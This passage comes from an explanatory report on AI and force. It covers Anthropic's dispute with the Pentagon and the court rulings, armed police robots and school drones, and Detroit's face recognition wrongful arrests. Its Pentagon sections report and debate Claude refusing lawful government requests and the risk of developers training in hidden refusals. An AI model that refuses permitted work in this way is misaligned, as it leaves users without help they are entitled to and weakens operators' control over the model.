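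The two sides also fell out over a military operation overseas, after an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it when talking to a software supplier. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted media articles identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how he could justify both threats, since invoking the Act would imply that the military needs a product that the designation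 treats as too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

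### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Under his January memo, any company that has signed a new AI contract with the Pentagon since then should have had to accept the "any lawful use" clause.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and described much of what the two had said about it as lies. He was criticising a competitor that was taking over his customer, so his opinion isn't neutral.

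The court's account of the leaked memo does not explain how the layer works, but the layer's value depends a lot on who controls it. If OpenAI runs filters on its own servers and can block a request, it has a safeguard that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. The Pentagon could choose whether to be bound by the filters if it can switch them off.

A supplier can also agree to "all lawful uses" in its contract and still deliver a model whose training makes it refuse some lawful requests, such as an analyst's request for a translation. The Pentagon therefore has to test for refusals whichever company it buys from.

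### The case for the Pentagon

Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts can stop the government from breaking them, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If a company may forbid a lawful military use because it thinks it unwise, another company could forbid the use of its model to help defend a particular ally. Commanders would then have to check whose software they were using to know what they were allowed to do. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

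People can also die because a model refuses a request. Suppose thirty drones are approaching a ship and the crew uses a language model to work out which to shoot first. If the model declines because the request resembles autonomous warfare, the crew loses seconds it may need. If a model refuses to translate a message about a roadside bomb, an analyst may be too late to warn a convoy.

The term "lethal autonomous warfare" is also open to interpretation. A supplier that decides whether the term covers the hypothetical depot gun, which fires only at drones, has some control over how the Army defends its depots. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed the only outside brief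 supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to switch to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. They are weaker reasons for barring every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

### The case for Anthropic

Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. He told Michael that the limits reflected how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise. Similarly, a crane manufacturer states a maximum load because it knows more than the builders about when the crane will fall over, even though they know more about building.

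Language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. They are also harder to test than software that only recognises trucks, because they can receive almost any text as input and testers can't easily know whether their trials resemble wartime use. But Amodei's argument, as the court summarises it, includes no error rate, so outsiders can't judge how far Claude falls short.

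The Pentagon's promise to use a model only lawfully gives the supplier less assurance than it seems to, because the Pentagon controls some of the rules. No American law bans autonomous weapons in general, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy on them, Directive 3000.09.

On surveillance, Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. Suppose an agency lawfully holds 300 million pages of public posts and purchased records about Americans. An analyst who reads 500 pages a day would need 2,400 working years to get through them, so most people in the files escape attention. Even if the law stayed the same, thousands of copies of a language model could read everything within days and list everyone who criticised the government. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its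 user intended.

Better models would weaken Anthropic's argument about weapons, because a future Claude might be reliable enough to use in them, but would strengthen its argument about surveillance, because a more capable model could extract more information from the same files.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California over the announcements of 27 February and the designation under Section 3252, a law about protecting sensitive military computer systems. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

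She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements. Hegseth had announced the ban the day after Amodei's statement and had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". In his risk memo, Michael listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the things that had increased the risk. The government also had not behaved as if it feared sabotage, since it kept negotiating after the ban and later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

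The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before acting. With that chance, Anthropic could have shown that Michael's memo was wrong to warn that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In court, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

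Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin thought a supplier arguing openly about its contract did not fit this description. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin also said the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, so her ruling doesn't oblige it to use Claude or accept Anthropic's limits.

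### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

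On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" covers only hostile acts, like the others on the list. The majority disagreed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered training Claude not to perform certain tasks to be manipulation, whatever the supplier's motive. Katsas wrote that the court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions".

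| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

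The two readings of the law are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. The findings about Hegseth's motive are much harder to reconcile. His announcement of 27 February supports Lin's finding, since much of it attacks Anthropic's attitude and ideology. But the D.C. Circuit's finding also has support, because three days earlier he had told Amodei exactly which contract term would prevent the designation. He may well have been angry about both Anthropic's attitude and the contract term.

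Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to counter threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that it doesn't cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

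Her objection is serious, because every developer trains its models to do some things and avoid others. If that is manipulation, the law could cover them all, including those that accept "any lawful use". The Pentagon would still have to show a reasonable national security concern, but courts give it a lot of latitude on such questions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection is now a supply-chain risk too.

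### How good was the evidence on refusals?

The D.C. Circuit's majority relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government requests. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, mentions that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the CDC case, which involved the commercial model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic later resolved the problems. A commercial model's refusal at a health agency is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat.

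The refusals involving threat assessments and intercepted messages are more relevant, since soldiers and intelligence analysts need help with both. They show that training a model for civilian use can make it refuse lawful military work. But Anthropic built Claude Gov to handle such requests. According to the evidence in California, its government customers had given only positive feedback about Claude's performance, apart from the dispute over usage restrictions. None of the published accounts describes Claude refusing a task during an actual operation.

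The courts also reached different conclusions about the dispute over the overseas operation. According to Steptoe's summary of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin found only that an executive had questioned a use, and noted that the record didn't explain why and that the Pentagon had identified no attempt to stop it.

Katsas's main argument, which does not depend on any of these incidents, was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage". Anthropic can't change a model on a classified network, but it could train the next model to refuse more requests.

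The Pentagon would test that model before using it and would easily notice if it refused every request about weapons, but it might miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare combat situation nobody thought to test. The concern is therefore reasonable, but any developer's model could contain such a hidden refusal, even by accident. Anthropic differed from other developers in that it had told the Pentagon which uses it opposed.

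### What happens next in court

On 13 October Anthropic asked for either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

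Appeals courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers one likely because the D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

The government appealed Lin's March suspension order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Neither Steptoe's October account nor Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's November account mentions an appeal against her final judgment.

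For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. According to Steptoe, the Pentagon must post a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database to apply the ban broadly, and had not done so by 19 October.

### What the presidential memorandum leaves to developers

While both cases were pending, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security. It applies to intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Agencies must ensure that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

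The memorandum affects each layer differently:

- Hosting. A supplier can't keep a remote off switch for a system that troops depend on.
- Filters. A supplier can't run a filter that blocks such a system's users on its own authority. A monitor like Claude Gov's, which can't block anything, would be acceptable.
- Training. The memorandum doesn't mention refusals that are already in the model when the government accepts it. The supplier has no control over the model after that, so such refusals seem compatible with the text. But officials could argue that a refusal prevents use of the system, or demand a model without it.
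- Contract. A promise not to use a model for surveillance doesn't physically stop anyone. A clause that lets the supplier withdraw the model after a breach might count as a capability to prevent use.

The "any lawful use" rule comes from Hegseth's January memo, which covers only Pentagon contracts. The memorandum does not contain it. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon might therefore still be able to accept a usage limit, provided the supplier could not switch the system off.

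A drawback of the ban on off switches is that a developer that discovers after delivery that its model sometimes invents enemy positions can warn the government but can't disable the model. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that no entity may disable, degrade or modify a system "without prior approval", which would at least allow the two sides to agree on a shutdown procedure in advance. The memorandum itself doesn't make clear whether approval can permit a shutdown or only a modification.

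As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it. This lets the government keep a model it can't easily replace, even if it objects to the supplier's terms.

The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, calls the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy "lip service". The ban doesn't address Amodei's objection, which was about surveillance that existing law allows. For example, an agency that used a model to read 300 million lawfully obtained pages might comply with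 every clause.

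## Armed police robots and drones: Dallas, San Francisco and Axon

Police may kill intentionally only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers who shoot someone often argue that the person was about to kill them. An officer operating a robot from behind a wall can't easily argue that, so the killing usually has to be justified by a danger to someone else. The first test came in July 2016, when Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot.

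### Dallas, 2016

On the evening of 7 July, Micah Johnson, a former Army reservist, opened fire on officers at a protest march. He killed four of them on the street, shot his way into a community college and killed a fifth from a second-floor window. Police then trapped him in an alcove off a hallway on the same floor. An officer would have had to cross about thirty feet of open floor to reach him. The standoff lasted more than four hours, according to *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018). Johnson taunted the negotiators, said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs around the city.

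Thompson (2020), in *Standoff*, describes the options that the SWAT team, the police unit for such situations, considered:

- Tear gas. Many officers didn't have their masks with them, and Johnson would probably have come out shooting.
- A hole in the wall for a sniper. Johnson heard an officer trying to force a door nearby, and the officer stopped for fear of provoking him.
- Heavy rifle fire through the wall. The team didn't know exactly where Johnson was, or whether all the students had left.
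- A robot with a shotgun. It moved slowly, so Johnson could probably have disabled it first.
- A robot with a bomb. This needed less precision, because the robot only had to get close.

Jeremy Borchardt, an explosives specialist, suggested using a pound of explosive. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused, since the team normally used a few grams. Hertel feared that the shock wave would injure officers, and that if they pulled back to a safe distance and the bomb failed, Johnson could escape. He agreed after Borchardt argued that once they were authorized to use deadly force, they could use any weapon.

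Police Chief David Brown made the final decision. He had asked for a creative plan, and his officers improvised one in "about 15, 20 minutes", he says in CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016). By his own account, reported by the German broadcaster DW, he asked how much explosive they would use, and his only guidance was not to bring the building down.

SWAT officers later said they had told Johnson the robot was bringing him a phone, according to iNFOnews. He shot at it anyway. Officers detonated the bomb just before 1:30 a.m., killing him while two students were still hiding in the building.

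The robot was a bomb-disposal machine that the department had bought in 2008. Officers drove it down the hallway by remote control and set off the explosive themselves. Wanebo avoids the word "robot" and calls it a remotely controlled vehicle, because it could do only what its operator commanded. A human was fully in the loop, so objections to the killing cannot rest on automation.

A grand jury declined to charge the officers on 31 January 2018. Prosecutors have to bring every police shooting before a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. But the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports. The local TV station WFAA requested the police file that October and received most of the video and photographs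 only in 2021. Until then, outsiders had little beyond the officers' own accounts to help them judge whether the killing had been necessary.

### When the officer is out of range

American courts ask whether a reasonable officer at the scene would have used the same force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court told judges to allow for the fact that police often make split-second decisions. Brown's officers had hours. Wanebo argues that courts should give police less benefit of the doubt when they have had time to think, and proposes four questions for such cases:

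1. How long did the officers have to decide?
2. Were non-lethal options available, practical and likely to work, and did the officers consider them?
3. Was the situation stable or still changing?
4. Was the suspect an imminent threat, or only in a position to become one?

He concludes that the bombing was reckless but reasonable. Johnson was the only person who could have told police where his bombs were, and the blast might have set off explosives he was carrying. But every alternative looked worse. Tear gas would probably have provoked a charge, and waiting would have let Johnson choose when to attack.

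The fourth question was the closest. Wanebo thinks the answer might have counted against the police if the danger had been confined to the hallway, since Johnson had not hit anyone during the standoff and was not an imminent threat when he died. Johnson's bomb threats decided the question in their favor, because he might have been able to set off a bomb with a mobile phone. Police had good reason to believe a man who had just killed five people, but there turned out to be no bombs, so the legal case for killing him rests heavily on a claim he made up.

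Thompson's account of the hallway is more alarming. Bullets had shredded the plasterboard walls, and Borchardt thought one would eventually hit an officer. But the team then moved back behind concrete, put up bulletproof panels and posted another robot with a camera so they could see if Johnson came out. Each of these measures made the officers safer and so weakened the argument that they had to kill him to protect themselves. An attack on the $151,000 robot wouldn't have justified killing him either, because it would have damaged only a machine.

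Lethal force can still be a last resort when every officer is safe. If a gunman is shooting students in a locked classroom, they are in the same danger whether the person who stops him is in the corridor or operating a robot from another building. In a standoff where the suspect can't reach anyone else, it is much harder to show that police can't wait.

Supporters of police robots can fairly reply that distance also helps spare suspects, because an officer who isn't in danger doesn't need to shoot first. Wanebo describes police using robots to deliver pizzas and phones to people in standoffs and to negotiate over a loudspeaker. In another of Wanebo's examples, a man with a rifle had been lying in a dip in a field for hours. Police distracted him with announcements and a low-flying helicopter while a robot crept up behind him and took the rifle with its claw. He soon surrendered.

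These anecdotes show that the outcome depends on what police have ready to put on the robot, though not how often robots save suspects. In Dallas, the team improvised with explosives, which it had on hand and had experience using. The story about the phone may also do harm, because the next gunman who hears that a robot is bringing him a phone has a reason to shoot at it.

### San Francisco, 2022

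San Francisco tried to decide in advance whether police robots could use lethal force. Its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, had to approve a policy on police equipment, and the first draft did not mention lethal force by robots. Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a ban on using robots for force against any person. Mission Local (2022) reported that the police replaced this with a clause that allowed robots as "a deadly force option" only when the risk of death to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available".

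The clause is badly worded, because a risk can't outweigh an option. It presumably meant that every other kind of force had to be worse. It did not limit how police could arm a robot, so it allowed a pound of explosive as well as a single bullet.

The board approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022, according to Axios' *New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force* (2022). Late amendments won over several supervisors. Only a few high-ranking officers could authorise a robot to use lethal force, and only after de-escalation and other alternatives had failed, California Globe reported.

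The requirement to try alternatives first was an improvement. The rule on rank may have added less, because the most senior officer in Dallas had already made the decision there, and he approved the bomb on the way to a hospital to meet the families of the dead. A senior officer makes the decision safer if he has time to question the plan and somebody to argue against it, as Hertel did at first.

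Police Chief William Scott called robots a "last resort option" for a time when mass violence was becoming more common (San Francisco Police Department, *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots*, 2022). According to The Robot Report, Mayor London Breed's office argued that police must be allowed to use technology that can end an attack and save lives.

KQED reported that the city's public defenders objected to giving police "the ability to kill community members remotely". Supervisor Dean Preston said police were already killing more people nationwide than in any other year on record, and that the city should look for ways to reduce force instead of adding new tools for it. Oakland's police had recently dropped a similar proposal after a public backlash.

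Protests outside City Hall followed, and a week after the first vote the board barred police from using robots for deadly force. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who switched sides, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities (Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022)). Other supervisors said the public had too little time to discuss the policy before the first vote.

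The two sides disagreed mainly about how police would behave once they were allowed to use lethal robots. If police used them only in cases like Dallas, the policy would rarely matter, but it might save several lives when it did. If having a robot made commanders less willing to wait, more people would die in ordinary standoffs, which are far more common. The single case in Dallas isn't enough to show which is more likely.

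### Laws and pledges

Other limits have gaps. A 2015 North Dakota law bars police from arming drones with lethal weapons, but lawmakers dropped less-lethal weapons from the ban before passing it. In 2018 Congress prohibited flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, but the agency's rules generally don't cover flights inside buildings.

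In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. Such a pledge can keep a manufacturer from selling a robot with a gun mount, but it would probably not have prevented the killing in Dallas, where the police had owned their robot for eight years before they taped a bomb to it. The robot's manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, did not sign the letter and, according to CNN, offered a shotgun as one of the robot's accessories.

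### Axon's drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, proposed a weapon meant not to kill. On 24 May 2022, a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to put drones armed with Tasers in schools (Barrett (2022), in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). He compared the drones to fire sprinklers.

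Smith's book *The End of Killing* describes such a drone launching automatically when a microphone with AI software detected gunfire. The system would also alert school security, administrators and the police, according to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*. The main safeguards in this design were the less-lethal weapon and the alerts, but an alert would protect a wrongly identified student only if somebody could stop the drone before it fired.

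Axon's AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials had spent more than a year on a narrower idea, a trial in which police would use a Taser drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. Members told The Markup (2023) that the board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings. A few weeks before the announcement, the board had voted eight to four against even the narrow trial, but set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead.

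Whether the trial would have saved lives depends on how often police would have used the Taser drone instead of shooting a suspect, and how often they would have used it instead of talking to him, which is safer. Tasers aren't harmless. Wanebo cites a 2015 Washington Post report that linked police use of them to about one death a week in the United States, though the link doesn't show that Tasers caused the deaths.

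Nine board members resigned on 6 June. Their main objections, in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), were that:

- the plan relied on constant, real-time camera surveillance, which the board had warned against for years and which would do most harm to communities that police already watch too closely;
- the drones had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings and would distract from real solutions;
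- Axon had broken its commitment to consult the board.

Axon paused the project and said it had only wanted to start a conversation, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). Barry Friedman, one of those who resigned, responded that Smith's public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Smith said it was unfortunate that members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

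The board had influenced Axon before, when the company kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting social media data. But the board could only advise, and its vote did not stop Smith from announcing a much larger project than the trial it had rejected. The public resignations worked better, but each member can use that form of pressure only once. The Markup reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

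### School drones in 2026

Another company has since put a similar idea into practice. Deltona High School in Florida began using drones from Mithril Defense, a Texas company that sells them under the name Campus Guardian Angel, in the autumn of 2026. Eight more schools in Florida and Georgia are preparing to adopt them, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter*. Florida provided $557,000 for its trial and Georgia $550,000. In May a House of Representatives committee said schools should be able to spend some federal safety grants on such drones if they are American-made and non-lethal (Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*).

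When a staff member presses a panic button, human pilots in Austin, not AI, launch and fly the nearest drones. The company aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds and incapacitate him within 60. If a student is carrying a gun but not shooting, the pilots can try to talk to him over the drone's two-way radio, but if he is shooting, they immediately use pepper gel or ram him, as a company director explains in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters* (2026).

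The drones could seriously injure people by ramming them. They weigh about two pounds and can hit a person at up to 60 miles an hour, with nearly three times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90. That risk of injury may be acceptable against someone who is killing children, but not against a student with a toy gun.

Most alarms may well be mistakes. Geo News cites a count of 233 incidents involving firearms at American schools in 2025. If staff at each of the country's more than 100,000 schools pressed the button by mistake just once every ten years, there would be over 10,000 false alarms a year, more than 40 for every real incident. A pilot with live video can recognise many of these false alarms, but 15 seconds is very little time to tell a gunman from a plain-clothes officer.

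Justin Marston, who runs the company, says it will ask local police before using force but won't wait for approval in an emergency. In a shooting, a private employee in Texas might therefore decide to use force against a teenager in Florida. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* reports that each team includes a commander who has typically done hostage rescues. That experience is valuable, but standards such as the United Nations principles were written for police officers, and the company would judge for itself when its drones are necessary.

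The drones may be most useful when officers send them in first. Chris Curran, an education professor at the University of Florida, points out that a drone can enter a room with a gunman before any person has to. In a demonstration in October, two drones circled a dummy as a distraction before an officer came in. At Uvalde, police took 77 minutes to confront and kill the gunman, and a drone might shorten such a delay. But Marston concedes that his drones can't break through doors and that a gunman could shoot them down.

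Nobody has used the drones in a real school shooting, so there is no record of lives saved or people wrongly hurt. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the approach rests on assumptions that don't match how shootings unfold, and that he would first ask schools whether they had already taken all the measures more likely to prevent deaths. If the schools publish the figures, the trials could at least show how often staff raise false alarms and how pilots respond to them. The drones weren't yet operational in at least five of the participating schools when officials spoke to USA Today. Broward County, a Florida district in the trial, said it had not authorised any specific drone capabilities, including pepper spray.

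## Police face recognition: judicial permission, second evidence and wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to work out whom to arrest, whereas police robots and drones act on someone whom a person has already picked out. If the software suggests the wrong man and nobody notices, officers may arrest him in good faith. Two controls could prevent this: permission from a judge, and a rule that police need evidence besides the match.

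### How a face search works

King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, explains the process. King, a computer scientist, wrote the report for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested. A search runs like this:

1. An operator uploads a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image.
2. The software finds the face and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features.
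3. It compares this template with those of the photos in a database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It lists the photos with the highest scores as candidates. The operator can set a threshold, so that only photos above a certain score appear, or ask for a fixed number of photos however low their scores are.
5. A person examines the candidates.

Each developer uses its own scale for the score, which is not the probability that two photos show the same person. With a higher threshold, a search returns fewer strangers but misses more suspects. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

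| Threshold | Suspects found, if their photo is in the database | Chance that a stranger's photo passes | Strangers' photos listed from 1 million | Strangers' photos listed from 49 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 490 |
| Medium | 93% | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 49 |
| High | 80% | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 5 |

A database 49 times as large contains about 49 times as many lookalikes. A poor image also gives the software fewer details to compare, so the real suspect's score falls towards the strangers' scores. The operator may then have to lower the threshold to find him. If the system always lists a fixed number of candidates and the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong.

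According to King, the best algorithms have reached 99.99% accuracy on 12 million police mugshots under ideal conditions. But a 2019 study he cites, by the US standards institute NIST, found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In King's own research, software tended to give higher scores to pairs of different African American people than to pairs of different white people, so using the same match threshold for everyone produces more false matches among Black people.

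### The arrest of Robert Williams

On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Much of what is known about the investigation comes from King and from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others filed for Williams. These are one side's allegations, but Detroit's police chief at the time called the detective's work "clearly sloppy".

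1. The image. A detective requested a search with a blurry still in which the cap and shadows hid part of the thief's face. King estimates that the eyes were 17 to 20 pixels apart. Developers had told him that below 35 pixels, false matches become much more likely. Detroit had no policy on image quality.
2. The search. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photos with two algorithms, and each listed 243 candidates. An expired driving licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list. The other list didn't include him, his newer licence photo appeared on neither, and the FBI's system found no candidates at all.
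3. The analyst. She picked out Williams by eye, although she rated the image "poor" and noted that she couldn't properly see the hairline, ears, eyebrows or chin. Her supervisor approved the choice within four minutes.
4. The handover. The state police's report warned in capital letters that the result was not a positive identification. Detroit's intelligence unit forwarded it without comparing the photos.
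5. The line-up. Detective Donald Bussa showed six photos to a security contractor who had never seen the thief and had only watched the same video. She knew that face recognition had produced a match, and had a still from the video with her to compare. She chose Williams.
6. The warrant request. Bussa mentioned the match and the line-up but left out their weaknesses. The sergeant who approved his request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience.
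7. The prosecutor and the magistrate. Both approved the request. Bussa hadn't sent them the video.

The line-up was not independent evidence, because it relied on the same video as the search. The software had listed Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing the same pictures was likely to choose him too. Better evidence was available from a salesperson who had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, though Shinola didn't want to force its staff to appear in court. Police also had a number plate that was linked to similar thefts but not to Williams. Nobody asked Williams where he had been at the time of the theft, when he was driving home from work outside Detroit.

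Police arrested him on 9 January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When officers showed him the still, he held it up to his face and said it wasn't him. They could see he was right but said they had no authority to release him, so he was held for about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges two weeks after the arrest.

By then Detroit had banned face recognition in cases of non-violent theft. The new rule didn't help Williams because nobody had checked the warrants police already had.

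His case was the first of its kind to be publicly reported, but there had been an earlier one. In July 2019, Detroit police jailed a 27-year-old man for more than two days after a face recognition search with a distorted still from a phone video, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU of Michigan notes that by the time of the settlement in 2024, there were three known wrongful arrests of this kind in Detroit, all of Black people.

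### What Detroit agreed to

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules, White (2024) reported. The agreement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) set out the main ones:

- Police may search only with still images, and only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. They may not use face recognition on live video or on mobile devices.
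- Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a candidate.
- Police may not hold a line-up unless they have other reliable evidence against the person. Witnesses see one photo at a time, and nobody may tell them about the match.
- Police may not arrest anyone on the strength of a match alone, or of a match and a line-up together. Two supervisors must approve a warrant request.
- Police must record the quality of the image and how many other photos of the candidate are in the database. If anyone faces charges, the prosecutor receives these records.

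The first rule would have prevented Williams's arrest, because his case was about shoplifting. In a robbery case, the ban on arrests based only on a match and a line-up would matter most, because a detective would have to look for evidence that didn't come from the software, such as phone location data or DNA. The record of other photos is also useful, as Williams's case shows. His current licence photo was in the database but the search didn't return it, which should have made everyone more doubtful of the match.

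A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, but only against breaches that somebody discovers. One of Williams's lawyers was more optimistic, saying that this "ensures that DPD will do what they say they will do" (Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024)). Detroit also had 180 days to audit its arrests and warrants that followed face recognition searches from February 2017 to August 2023. The results do not appear to have been published, so it is unclear how many other people police arrested without independent evidence.

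Mike Duggan, then Detroit's mayor, had argued in 2020 that the city should keep the tool. He blamed the arrest on poor policing and said nobody would give up DNA testing because a detective and a prosecutor had mishandled one case (WDET's *Duggan Defends Facial Recognition Tech After Detroit Police Misidentify Black Man*). He was right that careful detectives could have prevented the arrest. But laboratories can usually estimate how likely a DNA match is to occur by chance, and detectives can't get that estimate from a similarity score for a blurry still.

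### Whether police follow such rules elsewhere

Police in the Jacksonville area of Florida have made arrests based on a face recognition match alone, although the law requires other evidence, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. In one case, a sex offender trying to meet a 13-year-old girl sent an undercover officer two Facebook photos of another man. Police ran the photos through a face search and arrested the man in them, a supermarket assistant manager. A court then ordered him to live apart from his children.

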